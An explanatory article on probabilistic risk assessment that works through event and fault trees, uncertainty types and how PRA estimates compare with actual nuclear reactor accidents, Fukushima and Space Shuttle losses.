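# Why Probabilistic Risk Estimates Have Differed from Actual Accidents

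## How does a risk assessment produce a number, and what counts as a miss?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many countries call probabilistic safety assessment, is a method for estimating how often a complex system will suffer a serious accident. Analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate how often each will occur, and add up the frequencies. The main tools came from the American missile and space programmes, and nuclear engineers adopted them in the 1960s.

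Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because serious accidents are too rare to count. By 1975, American commercial reactors of the current type had run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. That record was too short to show whether a meltdown should happen once in a thousand reactor-years or once in a million. But pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough for engineers to keep statistics on them. PRA uses those statistics to estimate how often an accident that nobody has yet seen should happen.

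The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full study of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled two reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. An official review in 1978 endorsed the methods but found that the team had understated its uncertainties, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*.

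### Event trees and fault trees

An analysis starts from an initiating event, a disturbance that the plant's safeguards have to deal with, such as a broken pipe or the loss of the site's connection to the electricity grid. Analysts then draw an event tree, a diagram that follows the disturbance through the success or failure of each safeguard. In WASH-1400's teaching example, a large pipe breaks in the reactor's cooling system, and the safeguards are electric power, emergency core cooling, a system for removing radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment building itself. Four safeguards that can each work or fail give 2⁴ = 16 paths, but about half are impossible because none of the other systems can run without electric power. Each remaining path is an accident sequence. According to the study's appendix *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), Rasmussen's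 team adapted event trees from the decision trees of business analysts and changed the name because a reactor's largely automatic safety systems leave few decisions to make.

Every branch needs a probability, but whole safety systems fail too rarely for analysts to estimate one directly from past failures. Instead, they work backward using a fault tree. They put the system's failure at the top, list its possible direct causes, then the possible causes of those, and continue until they reach failures for which data exist.

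Two kinds of junction connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below is enough. The NRC study illustrates it with the loss of power to a reactor's safety equipment, which needs alternating current to drive it and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either one disables the equipment. If each loss has a probability of 0.001, the failure at the top has a probability of 0.002. (The exact figure is 0.001999, because simple addition counts twice the tiny chance of losing both. Analysts usually ignore the difference.)

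An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together. Alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on the site, so the plant loses it only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a one-in-ten failure and a one-in-a-hundred failure have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring together. Most of the very small numbers in a PRA come from multiplying probabilities this way.

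At their lowest level, the trees use failure rates for components and error rates for operators and maintenance. A few hundred reactor-years had produced too few failures for Rasmussen's team to estimate these rates, so the team used data from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, and raised the rates for equipment that would have to work in hot steam and radiation.

The last step is to assemble the pieces. The frequency of one sequence is the frequency of its initiating event times the probability of each failure that follows. Adding the sequences that end in serious damage to the reactor's fuel gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year:

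core damage frequency = sum over all damaging sequences of (initiating frequency × failure probability × failure probability × …)

A modern reactor model may add up the frequencies of thousands or even millions of accident sequences. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) explains the total with an example. If 100 reactors run for ten years, they accumulate 1,000 reactor-years, and at a core damage frequency of 0.001 per reactor-year, one should expect one accident.

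"Expect" here refers to an average, and the events don't come at regular intervals. If a plant loses its grid connection 0.05 times a year on average, the average gap between losses is twenty years, but about 63% of the gaps will be shorter than that, and a few long ones will raise the average.

### The two-pump plant

In a hypothetical plant, a disturbance interrupts normal cooling once every ten years on average. Two backup pumps then receive a signal to start, and either one can provide enough cooling alone. Each fails to start one time in a hundred. If both fail, the operators can try to restore cooling another way, and they fail one time in ten.

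| Step | Probability | Frequency up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | – | 0.1 per year |
| One pump fails | 0.01 | 0.001 per year |
| The other pump fails too | 0.01 | 0.00001 per year |
| Operators fail to restore cooling | 0.1 | 0.000001 per year |

The plant should therefore suffer an accident about once in a million years of operation: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

In a fleet of a hundred such plants, there would be ten disturbances a year. A given pump would fail to start about once a decade, and both pumps would fail together about once in a thousand years. Engineers can therefore gather evidence on the separate inputs, but most of the reassurance comes from the claim that double failures are a hundred times rarer than single ones, which is a result of the multiplication.

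That multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently, meaning that one pump's failure leaves the other's chance of failing at 0.01. Bartel gives the counterexample of two pumps that both fail because someone maintained them incorrectly. The WASH-1400 team warned that analysts who treat all failures as independent can make serious errors, and it spent much of its effort looking for links between failures.

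The operators' figure has to describe a crew that has just lost both pumps, which may perform quite differently from a crew on an ordinary shift. The mathematics allows a probability to depend on earlier events in the sequence, but analysts have to know how strong the dependence is. This tree also accounts for operators helping but not for them doing harm, since it has no branch in which they switch off a running pump.

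All four inputs must also stay constant. If the pumps wear or the owner cuts the maintenance staff, the calculation no longer describes the plant. The total accident frequency equals the frequency of this one sequence only if no other sequence leads to an accident. A fire or a flood would add another term, and analysts who never considered floods have in effect given them a frequency of zero.

### Chance, ignorance and the published range

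Suppose somebody knew for certain that the plant's true accident frequency was one in a million per year. That person still could not say whether the plant would have an accident, or when. This is chance variation, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. PRAs usually represent it with the Poisson distribution, which applies to independent events that strike at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the probability of exactly R accidents in T years is

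(λT)ᴿ × e^(−λT) / R!

and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when λT is small. For the two-pump plant over forty years it comes to about one in 25,000.

In practice nobody knows the true rate. Specialists call this epistemic uncertainty. More information can reduce it, unlike the uncertainty about the next throw of a fair die, which is due to chance. The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because chance variation is one reason the true rate is hard to find. If a pump with a true failure rate of one in a hundred is tested a hundred times, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures and an 8% chance of seeing three or more, so two engineers who each ran this test could reach very different estimates of the pump's failure rate.

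Analysts express their uncertainty about the rate as a spread of possible values. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of questions and answers by NRC staff, gives an example in which the core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below one in a million and a 5% chance of being above one in 10,000. The median is one in 100,000, so the error factor (the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) is 10. The mean is 2.7 in 100,000, well above the median, because a small chance of a high frequency pulls the average up. Comparing an estimate with the accident record requires knowing which of these figures it is.

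A PRA is subject to several kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs. For example, the pumps may fail three times in a hundred rather than once. Model uncertainty concerns how the analysts represented the plant, such as whether they can treat the pumps as independent or whether one pump really delivers enough water. Completeness uncertainty concerns scenarios missing from the model.

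Only parameter uncertainty is easy to carry through the calculation, because a computer can vary the inputs and record how the total changes. Analysts usually handle model uncertainty by changing an assumption and reporting the effect separately, and they typically put no number on completeness uncertainty. As a result, Siu and colleagues write, published ranges typically represent parameter uncertainty alone. Even so, in most of the full-scope reactor studies of the 1980s that they review, the 95th percentile was nearly ten or more times the 5th. Such a range describes where the accident frequency would lie if the model were right and the list of scenarios complete, so reading it as a range for the real frequency overstates what the analysts calculated.

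Even a careful assessment like WASH-1400 can leave out risks. The report could not fully cover sabotage, because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability. It also conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence, though it judged it unlikely that a missing one would change the overall risk much. Such omissions can only lower the estimate, since each missing sequence would have added to the total. Errors in the inputs can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, some early PRAs used experts' estimates of how often initiating events occur, which later statistics showed were too high.

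### When an accident counts against an estimate

A miss is an estimate, made before an accident, that gave too low a frequency, left out the scenario that occurred, or did both.

A single accident can be enough to establish an omission, because anyone can check whether the model included the scenario. Suppose that a flood disables both pumps at the two-pump plant. The tree includes the failure of both pumps, but the analysts calculated its probability by multiplying the probabilities of two separate mechanical failures. Neither figure accounted for floods, so the model omitted this scenario. If instead a seized bearing stops one pump and an unrelated stuck valve stops the other, the model covers the accident even though it mentions neither part. Siu and colleagues point out that each scenario in a PRA represents a group of possibilities and shouldn't be expected to reproduce an exact chain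 of events. Distinguishing the two cases takes judgment, because any accident will seem omitted if it is described in enough detail and covered if it is described loosely enough.

Analysts also deliberately leave out scenarios that seem unimportant to the decision or fall outside the agreed scope. If one of these scenarios leads to an accident, it still counts as a miss for the published number, even if the report stated its limits and readers were at fault for treating a partial total as the whole.

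Showing that a frequency was too low is harder, and the strength of the evidence from one accident depends on how long the plants have operated in total. WASH-1400's figure of one in 20,000 per year, applied to a hundred reactors for twenty years, implies about a one-in-ten chance of at least one core melt, so a melt in that period would be only mildly surprising. For a hundred two-pump plants over forty years, a frequency of one in a million per year implies a 0.4% chance of any accident, while one in 10,000 implies a 33% chance. An accident would therefore be about eighty times as probable under the higher figure. Someone who had previously thought the lower figure eighty times as likely to be correct should now think the two about equally likely. The accident would be considerable evidence against the lower figure but would not refute it, since very unlikely things do happen.

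Hindsight can also make a correct risk estimate look wrong. If a thousand plants each have a correctly estimated accident risk of one in 10,000 per year, about one of them should have an accident over ten years. Investigators will find the low estimate in that plant's files, but nobody will investigate the other 999 plants.

Siu and colleagues go further and hold that PRAs do not make predictions at all. In their view, if the next accident follows an improbable sequence, the PRA was not necessarily wrong, just as a throw of double six does not discredit someone who called seven the most likely total. The comparison is fair for one throw. Taken strictly, though, it would mean that almost no accident could count against any PRA, which cannot be right for a method that regulators use to make decisions. A core damage frequency implies how often core damage should occur over the long run, and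 a fault tree implies how equipment fails, so both can be tested. NRC researchers have compared PRA figures for the reliability of whole safety systems with operating experience and found reasonable agreement for four of five types, with too little data to judge the fifth. This supports the lower levels of the calculation, but it does not test whether several systems can fail together or whether the list of accidents is complete.

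Some accidents follow a good estimate. Suppose the analysts at the two-pump plant had reported a serious risk of flooding and asked for a wall, and the owners had declined to build one. The flood would not count as a miss, because the fault would lie in the owners' decision and a better calculation would not have prevented it.

An accident counts as a miss only if someone had estimated its risk beforehand. A disaster at a plant without a PRA may reveal a great deal about the dangers of that industry, but it cannot show that PRAs underestimate risk. Neither can an estimate made afterwards, when analysts already knew what to look for. The estimate must also cover the kind of system and failure involved. WASH-1400 covered water-cooled American reactors, so an accident at a gas-cooled reactor could not count against it. Its figure was for core melting, which is more severe than the core damage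 that later studies usually count.

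## How far apart are the estimates and the accident record?

Reactors around the world have had roughly eight times as many accidents as current American PRAs would imply. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at one Japanese site, several researchers divided the number of reactor accidents by the reactor-years of operation. Siu and colleagues collected their results, which range from about 100 to 2,000 accidents per million reactor-years. PRAs for 61 American reactors give a mean of about 50 per million reactor-years, with individual plants between 4 and 100. The calculated figures for new designs range from 0.04 to 2 per million reactor-years.

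### Counting the accidents

Reactor-years are easy to count, but people disagree about which accidents belong in the total. Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted in 1979, and Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, clearly suffered core damage. Apart from those two and Fukushima, which accidents to include is a matter of judgment. Cochran counted eleven cases in 2011 by including experimental and early reactors. Removing the questionable cases from Cochran's 2012 data leaves six: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the three Fukushima reactors and Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan.

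*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) leaves out experimental reactors but includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, for a total of eight damaged cores. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) treats Fukushima as a single accident and counts three.

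| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 8 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 5 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 4 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 3 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 2 |

The highest published figure, 2 per 1,000 reactor-years, comes from a much smaller group of reactors. Cochran counted only boiling-water reactors with the two types of containment most like Fukushima's. These reactors had three damaged cores in 1,900 reactor-years. A group chosen to match reactors that have just failed will have a high rate.

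### What 5 in 100,000 would predict

Cochran counts six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years. At a frequency of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number is 15,400 × 0.00005 = 0.77. The Poisson formula gives a 46% chance of no accident, 36% of exactly one, 14% of two and 3.5% of three. The probability of six or more is about 0.00015, or one in 6,500.

That calculation assumes the accidents were independent, but the three Fukushima reactors failed in the same disaster. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there are four accidents, and the probability of four or more is about 0.008, or one in 125. Raju defends counting Fukushima as three because each reactor contributes its own operating years to the total. This is right for calculating the average number of damaged cores per reactor-year. But 0.008 is the fairer figure for testing whether chance could explain the record, because the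 three failures weren't independent.

The record looks quite different for the United States alone, where light-water reactors (the ordinary water-cooled kind) had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the PRA mean, the expected number of accidents over that time is 0.19 and the chance of at least one is 17%, so the American record is not surprising.

These counts stop around 2012. More than 400 reactors operate worldwide, so each year adds more than 400 reactor-years. Another 5,000 reactor-years without a damaged core would raise the expected number to about 1.0 and the probability of six or more to 0.0007, or of four or more to 0.02.

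### Raju's test

Raju calculates the probability, given the accident record, that the true frequency of core damage is as low as manufacturers calculate. The Bayesian method used starts by treating every frequency as equally likely, then revises those probabilities in light of the accidents. For the EPR, a French design with a calculated frequency of 7.08 in 10 million, the probability is 5 × 10⁻²⁴. For Westinghouse's AP1000, at 5.09 in 10 million, it is 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Counting Fukushima as a single accident raises the EPR's figure to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is still negligible.

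To allow for the possibility that reactors have become safer, Raju also lets the accident frequency fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, by a factor of up to 50 since the first commercial reactors. This raises the probability that the EPR's estimate is right to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or to 10⁻¹¹ if Fukushima is counted as one accident. Another version assumes that French reactors are twice as safe as the world average, and gives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ that the EPR's figure for large releases of radioactivity is right.

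These numbers are weaker evidence against the manufacturers' claims than they appear, because the claims are about new designs and the accidents happened at old ones. Raju's observed rate is more than 700 times the EPR figure. A model that allows at most a fifty-fold improvement nearly rules out the manufacturers' claim before anyone applies it to the accident data. The test does show that the historical fleet was far less safe than the EPR is supposed to be, but Areva, the EPR's manufacturer, could accept that and still defend its estimate.

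A 700-fold improvement is still a remarkable claim, and operating reactors could not confirm it in any useful time. Showing with 95% confidence that the accident frequency is below 7.08 in 10 million per reactor-year would take over four million reactor-years without an accident, or more than 10,000 years for a fleet of 400 EPRs.

Raju did not test the estimate of 5 in 100,000 that describes existing American plants. The simple version of the same formula gives it a probability of about one in eight million, or one in 65,000 with Fukushima counted once. This result counts much more strongly against the estimate than the Poisson test does, partly because Raju includes more accidents and partly because the formula starts by assuming that every frequency is equally likely. That assumption favours high answers, because it gives the range from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 as much weight as everything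 below 1 in 1,000.

### Are reactors interchangeable?

Siu and colleagues reject the worldwide comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as "exchangeable", or nominally identical and unchanging over time. Reactors differ in design, site, backup equipment and regulator, and owners have changed their plants a great deal since Three Mile Island. Even among American boiling-water reactors, the calculated frequencies vary about twentyfold. Most of the results behind the 5 in 100,000 date from 2008 or later, while the accident record goes back to the start of the industry.

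The Poisson test doesn't require reactors to be alike, however. If each has its own accident frequency, the expected number of accidents is the sum of those frequencies over all the years of operation, so only the average matters. The serious part of the objection is that the average for the world's reactors, over their whole history, may have been far higher than 5 in 100,000. PRAs from earlier decades can be used to check this.

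The American plant studies of the mid-1990s implied an average of about 1 accident in 10,000 per reactor-year. Applied worldwide, that rate gives 1.5 expected accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, with a 7% chance of four or more and a 0.5% chance of six or more. Earlier PRAs gave even higher figures. Minogue (1983) reports in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo, that the PRAs published by the start of that year averaged about 3 in 10,000. That rate gives 4.6 expected accidents and about a 32% chance of six or more, so the accident record is consistent with those earlier estimates.

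That defends the PRAs of the early 1980s, which came out after Three Mile Island, but it is a weaker defense of WASH-1400, which came out before. WASH-1400's estimate was also 5 in 100,000. Siu and colleagues call the match with today's mean largely a coincidence, since WASH-1400 did not quantify core damage from fires, floods and earthquakes. Raju counts about 2,050 reactor-years worldwide by 1980. At WASH-1400's frequency, the chance of a core melt anywhere by then was under 10%, and it was lower for American reactors alone. Three Mile Island was therefore moderate evidence that the study's estimate was too low.

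One can also count only reactors more like the American ones. Excluding Chernobyl, whose design was very different, and the experimental Fermi 1 leaves Three Mile Island and Fukushima. At a rate of 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, the probability of two or more events is at most 18%, because the total operating years used here still include those of the excluded reactors. Adding back Greifswald, a water-cooled reactor, makes three events, and the probability of three or more is at most 4%. But all these exclusions are made after the fact, and with enough of them a defender of the estimates could explain away almost any record.

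The accident record is compatible with improvement over time but too small to demonstrate it. Of the three accidents that Benjamin and colleagues counted, two occurred in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the next 11,000. If the accident frequency had never changed, there would still be an 18% chance of at least two of the three occurring that early.

The objection therefore removes most of the conflict between the accident record and the PRAs of American plants, but it doesn't show that those PRAs are right. From the American record alone, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range of 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. That range is wide enough that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction and still fall inside it.

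### Near misses as evidence

Core damage is too rare to settle the question, so the NRC also studied precursors, events that went part of the way towards a serious accident. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports that American plant owners had filed between 1969 and 1979. They examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which they judged 52 significant.

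For each precursor, they used event trees to estimate the chance that it would have ended in severe core damage. If a plant lost its emergency pumps for a week, they estimated the chance that the pumps would be needed that week and that the backups would fail too. An event with a one-in-a-hundred chance of core damage counted as a hundredth of an accident. They added up these fractions and divided by the reactor-years to get a frequency based on far more events than the accidents alone.

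The estimate was between 1.7 and 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, which is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure. Three events contributed heavily: the Three Mile Island accident, the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and the 1978 loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California. Many of the individual inputs agreed with WASH-1400 to within a factor of ten, but differences of that size can multiply into a large gap in the total. For example, two inputs that are each six times too low make their product 36 times too low.

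Three Mile Island accounted for about half the total. William Cottrell, whose centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the project, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied within months that the study had overestimated the frequency by a factor of thirty. If so, the true range was about 6 to 15 in 100,000, close to the estimate in WASH-1400. According to Minogue, the industry's reviewers thought that the event trees did not match the plants' actual equipment, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising. These complaints are legitimate. But the reviewers also counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from after 1979, which automatically lowers the rate. They also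 lowered the estimate to account for repairs made after Three Mile Island and other accidents, which matter for future risk but do not change how dangerous the plants were in the 1970s.

After considering the reviews, the contractors lowered their range only to between 1.3 and 3.5 in 1,000. Minogue left out the three largest events, assuming that repairs had dealt with them, and found the result "not inconsistent" with the PRA average of 3 in 10,000. Leaving those events out is a reasonable way to estimate the risk in 1983, but it cannot show that the earlier PRAs were accurate, because those events were the hardest test of them.

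*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compares the industry's risk figures with the NRC's, event by event. It was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record. The industry's figures averaged 11.8% of the NRC's for the ten worst precursors in the 1982 study and 12.7% for ten serious safety violations since 2000. Lochbaum concludes that the gap has barely narrowed in decades.

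But Lochbaum's own figures suggest that the typical gap shrank from about fiftyfold in the first group of cases to eightfold in the second, once Three Mile Island is excluded. Both sides gave that accident 100% because the core had melted, which raised the first average. The industry's figures for the other nine cases averaged about 2% of the NRC's. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favours cases where the NRC's figure was high. Even so, an eightfold disagreement about the same event is as large as the gap between the worldwide record and the American PRA mean.

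Later precursor studies give estimates much closer to those of the PRAs. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the American frequency fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island. Their estimate for 1980 onwards is about 6 in 100,000, practically the same as the PRA mean. Their regional comparison also supports the objection that reactors differ. The estimate for Eastern Europe over its whole history is about 5 in 10,000 even without Chernobyl, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for Western and Northern Europe and Canada together. Outside the United States, though, they had to convert scores on an international severity scale into probabilities, which they call very imprecise.

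This agreement is weaker than it looks, because analysts use PRA models to judge how close each precursor came to core damage. A model that omits a route to an accident will also underrate the near misses along that route. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Without the events of 2011, the combined estimate for Japan, Korea and India is 1.4 in 10,000, not far from Western Europe's. The 2011 events at Fukushima and a neighbouring plant add another 12 in 10,000, and a precursor study completed in 2010 would have given little warning of them.

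### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one loss in every 67 flights. NASA's managers had once put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and contractors' early estimates varied widely, but later probabilistic risk assessments were far closer to the record.

| Estimate per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
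|---|---|---|
| 1 in 131 (1995) | 1.0 | 28% |
| 1 in 234 (1998) | 0.6 | 11% |
| 1 in 67 (2006) | 2.0 | 60% |
| 1 in 85 (2009) | 1.6 | 47% |

The two losses are consistent with all four estimates, but all four came after Challenger, and the last two came after Columbia as well. In the *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues write that their estimate of 1 in 85 "highly agrees" with the flight history, then two losses in 129 flights. They already knew about both accidents, so their estimate was not a prediction. It also described the Shuttle of 2009, with its repairs, inspections and crew rescue plans, whereas the losses had happened to earlier versions.

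Hamlin (2011) made a better comparison in *Shuttle Risk Progression* by calculating the risk of earlier versions of the shuttle. The analysis started with NASA's latest model, which incorporated thirty years of experience, and worked backward, undoing design changes to restore the dangers they had removed. Boyer (2017) also describes this process in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of NASA training slides.

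By this reckoning, the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew, and the rest of the first 25 flights each had a chance of about 1 in 10. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over those flights because nobody had addressed its main causes. It then fell in steps, to about 1 in 17 with the changes made after Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and to 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. The risk also rose at times. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%.

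Seen this way, the PRAs of the 1990s look much worse. Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that studies made a dozen years after the first launch were still many times more optimistic than the retrospective figures.

The retrospective model has the weakness of hindsight, because its inputs for booster failure and debris strikes reflect the two accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that without that knowledge, a detailed PRA at the time of Challenger would have found about a fifth of the risk. The model may also overestimate the risk. If every flight up to Challenger had a risk of 1 in 12 and every later flight 1 in 90, the lowest values the model gives for each period, the programme would have been expected to lose 3.3 vehicles, and the chance of losing two or fewer would have been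 about 36%. With the model's actual values, the expected number of losses is higher and the chance of two or fewer is lower.

The record of other rockets makes a failure rate near 1 in 10 plausible for a young launcher. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed, about one in eleven. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that PRAs tend to give lower figures because they usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have exposed many of its faults. The early Shuttle crews flew on an immature vehicle, so the mature figure was too low for them. The reactor comparison has a similar mismatch, because it sets estimates for recent plants against the industry's whole history.

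### Which records get examined

Researchers published many of the reactor counts soon after Fukushima, and a rate calculated just after an accident is higher than one calculated just before. Just before Fukushima, Cochran's 2012 list would have contained three accidents in about 14,570 reactor-years. If the true rate were 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the probability of three or more accidents in that time would be about 4%. A few days later, the probability of a record at least as bad would be about 0.7% if Fukushima counts as one accident, or 0.01% if it counts as three. People who do this calculation only after disasters will tend to find that the estimates were too low, even when the estimates were right.

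The choice of industries creates a similar problem. Reactors and the Shuttle became the standard examples partly because they had famous accidents. Counting every reactor-year, including the uneventful ones, is much better than looking only at disasters, but it corrects the bias only within one industry. A fair test of PRA would list the published estimates for all kinds of systems, including those that never failed, and compare the total number of accidents expected with the number that occurred.

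Accident-free records need the same caution. Indian officials cited their reactors' clean history as evidence of safety, but Raju points out that it covered only 394 reactor-years. Even with a core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there was a 67% chance of no accident in that period. The American record since 1980 is much longer, with 3,440 reactor-years over nearly four decades without core damage. The chance of such a record is 84% if the frequency is 5 in 100,000 and 36% if it is 3 in 10,000, so the record favours the lower figure by a factor of only 2.4.

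## How much risk lay in scenarios that nobody modelled?

Leaving one scenario out of a risk study can make the true risk a hundred times the published figure. When the published figure is lower, omitting a less likely scenario is enough to cause an error that large. The clearest case is Fukushima, where the plant's risk studies left out the kind of event that destroyed three reactors.

Analysts leave scenarios out because they agreed at the start not to cover a hazard, judged it negligible, or never thought of it.

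### Excluded, dismissed or unforeseen

Agreed exclusions are the easiest to find, because reports usually state them. EDF Energy's core damage frequency for the British version of the EPR, 7.1 in 10 million per reactor-year, is a partial total because it leaves out earthquakes, although it covers failures inside the plant and other external hazards. Earthquakes may still have been examined separately. According to ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, European regulators expect plant owners to use other methods where PRA techniques cannot yet handle an external hazard.

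Many early PRAs also covered only reactors running at power. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a reactor stops, so the fuel still needs cooling. During shutdown, maintenance crews take backup equipment out of service, sometimes lower the water level in the reactor, and may open the containment building. *A probabilistic safety assessment of the standard French 900MWe pressurized water reactor* (1990) included these periods and found that the risk of an accident during shutdown could rival the risk at full power. Where the two risks are equal, a study that covers only full power includes half of the total.

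Analysts also leave out hazards that look too small to matter, a step they call screening. Lochbaum (2000) objected in *Failing the Grade* that American plant studies assumed the reactor's pressure vessel could not fail, even though the Yankee Rowe plant had shut down because its vessel had become brittle. No commercial reactor's vessel has burst, so this assumption has not caused the studies to miss an actual accident.

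Screening did more harm with floods. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysts generally discounted external floods before 2011. Those who considered them tended to focus on extreme floods that would rise above a plant's defences. Inspections of American plants after Fukushima showed that much lower floods could also be dangerous, because water could get in through failed seals or along routes that nobody had analysed.

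Hazards that nobody imagined are harder to document, since people discover them only after they occur. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers, leading physicists who knew that the stakes were high, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion reached 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium in the bomb, which produced most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

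### Fukushima

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. At least four sections of the fault slipped within a short time, and many earthquake experts had not imagined that they could slip together. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, but diesel generators took over, and the operators worked through their procedures fairly calmly.

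The tsunami arrived about fifty minutes later. *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Epstein, 2011) reports that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), put its height at 14 metres. Debris wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors. Water flooded the electrical equipment and left only one generator on the site working, at Unit 6.

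Vehicles carrying mobile power supplies began to arrive about six hours after the power failed. Workers did not finish the first connection, to a system at Unit 2, until the following afternoon. Minutes later, hydrogen exploded in the Unit 1 building, where the fuel had already overheated, and the blast destroyed the connection. Fuel damage in Unit 2 began more than 72 hours after the earthquake, and grid power did not return for more than nine days. Three reactors melted down, and the authorities evacuated about 150,000 people, according to a Nuclear Energy Agency report quoted by Lowry (2021).

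TEPCO's risk studies of the plant covered accidents that begin with failures inside it or with the loss of the grid connection. TEPCO had received warnings about tsunamis higher than the plant could withstand, but the studies did not include tsunamis, so they left out the cause of the accident.

Adding a tsunami to the list of initiating events would have fixed only part of the problem. Siu, Marksberry and colleagues reviewed the accident for the NRC in *PSA Technology Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2013), and the 2016 update restates their concerns about PRAs in general. One concern is that analysts usually modelled a single reactor, as if everything else on the site were normal. A model of Unit 2 alone has no branch in which Unit 1 explodes and cuts the new power connection. It may also assume that staff and equipment are available when the neighbouring reactors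 need them at the same time.

Analyses of what happens after core damage also typically stopped 48 to 72 hours after the initial disturbance, so a simulation of Unit 2 would have ended before its fuel was damaged. The plant's accident procedures similarly assumed that only one reactor would be damaged, that alternating current would be available or soon restored, and that batteries and communications would work.

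Some events at Fukushima would have been hard to include in any list of accident scenarios. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but its building exploded on 15 March because hydrogen had flowed in from Unit 3 through shared exhaust pipes. The explosion drew the emergency team's attention to Unit 4's spent fuel pool. American plant studies had also left out such pools because they counted only damage to fuel in the reactor, an omission Lochbaum had complained about a decade earlier.

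Tsunamis were certainly omitted, but the effect on the total depends on how often one that large reaches the site. If one came every 1,000 years on average and the reactors never survived it, tsunamis alone would add 1 in 1,000 to each reactor's annual accident frequency, which is twenty times the mean of the American PRAs.

But assuming that no reactor survives can overstate the risk. Siu and colleagues call this "game over" modelling and warn that it hides the value of watertight doors, early warnings and repairs. Units 5 and 6 went through the same tsunami without core damage, partly because workers installed temporary pumps to cool them, although both had been shut down before the earthquake.

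### A flood at the two-pump plant

In the two-pump plant, the modelled sequence leads to an accident once in a million years. Suppose the analysts forgot a flood that comes once in 10,000 years, disables both pumps and makes it impossible to restore cooling. Even if they got both pumps' failure rates exactly right, the true accident frequency would be 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101 per year, about a hundred times the calculated one.

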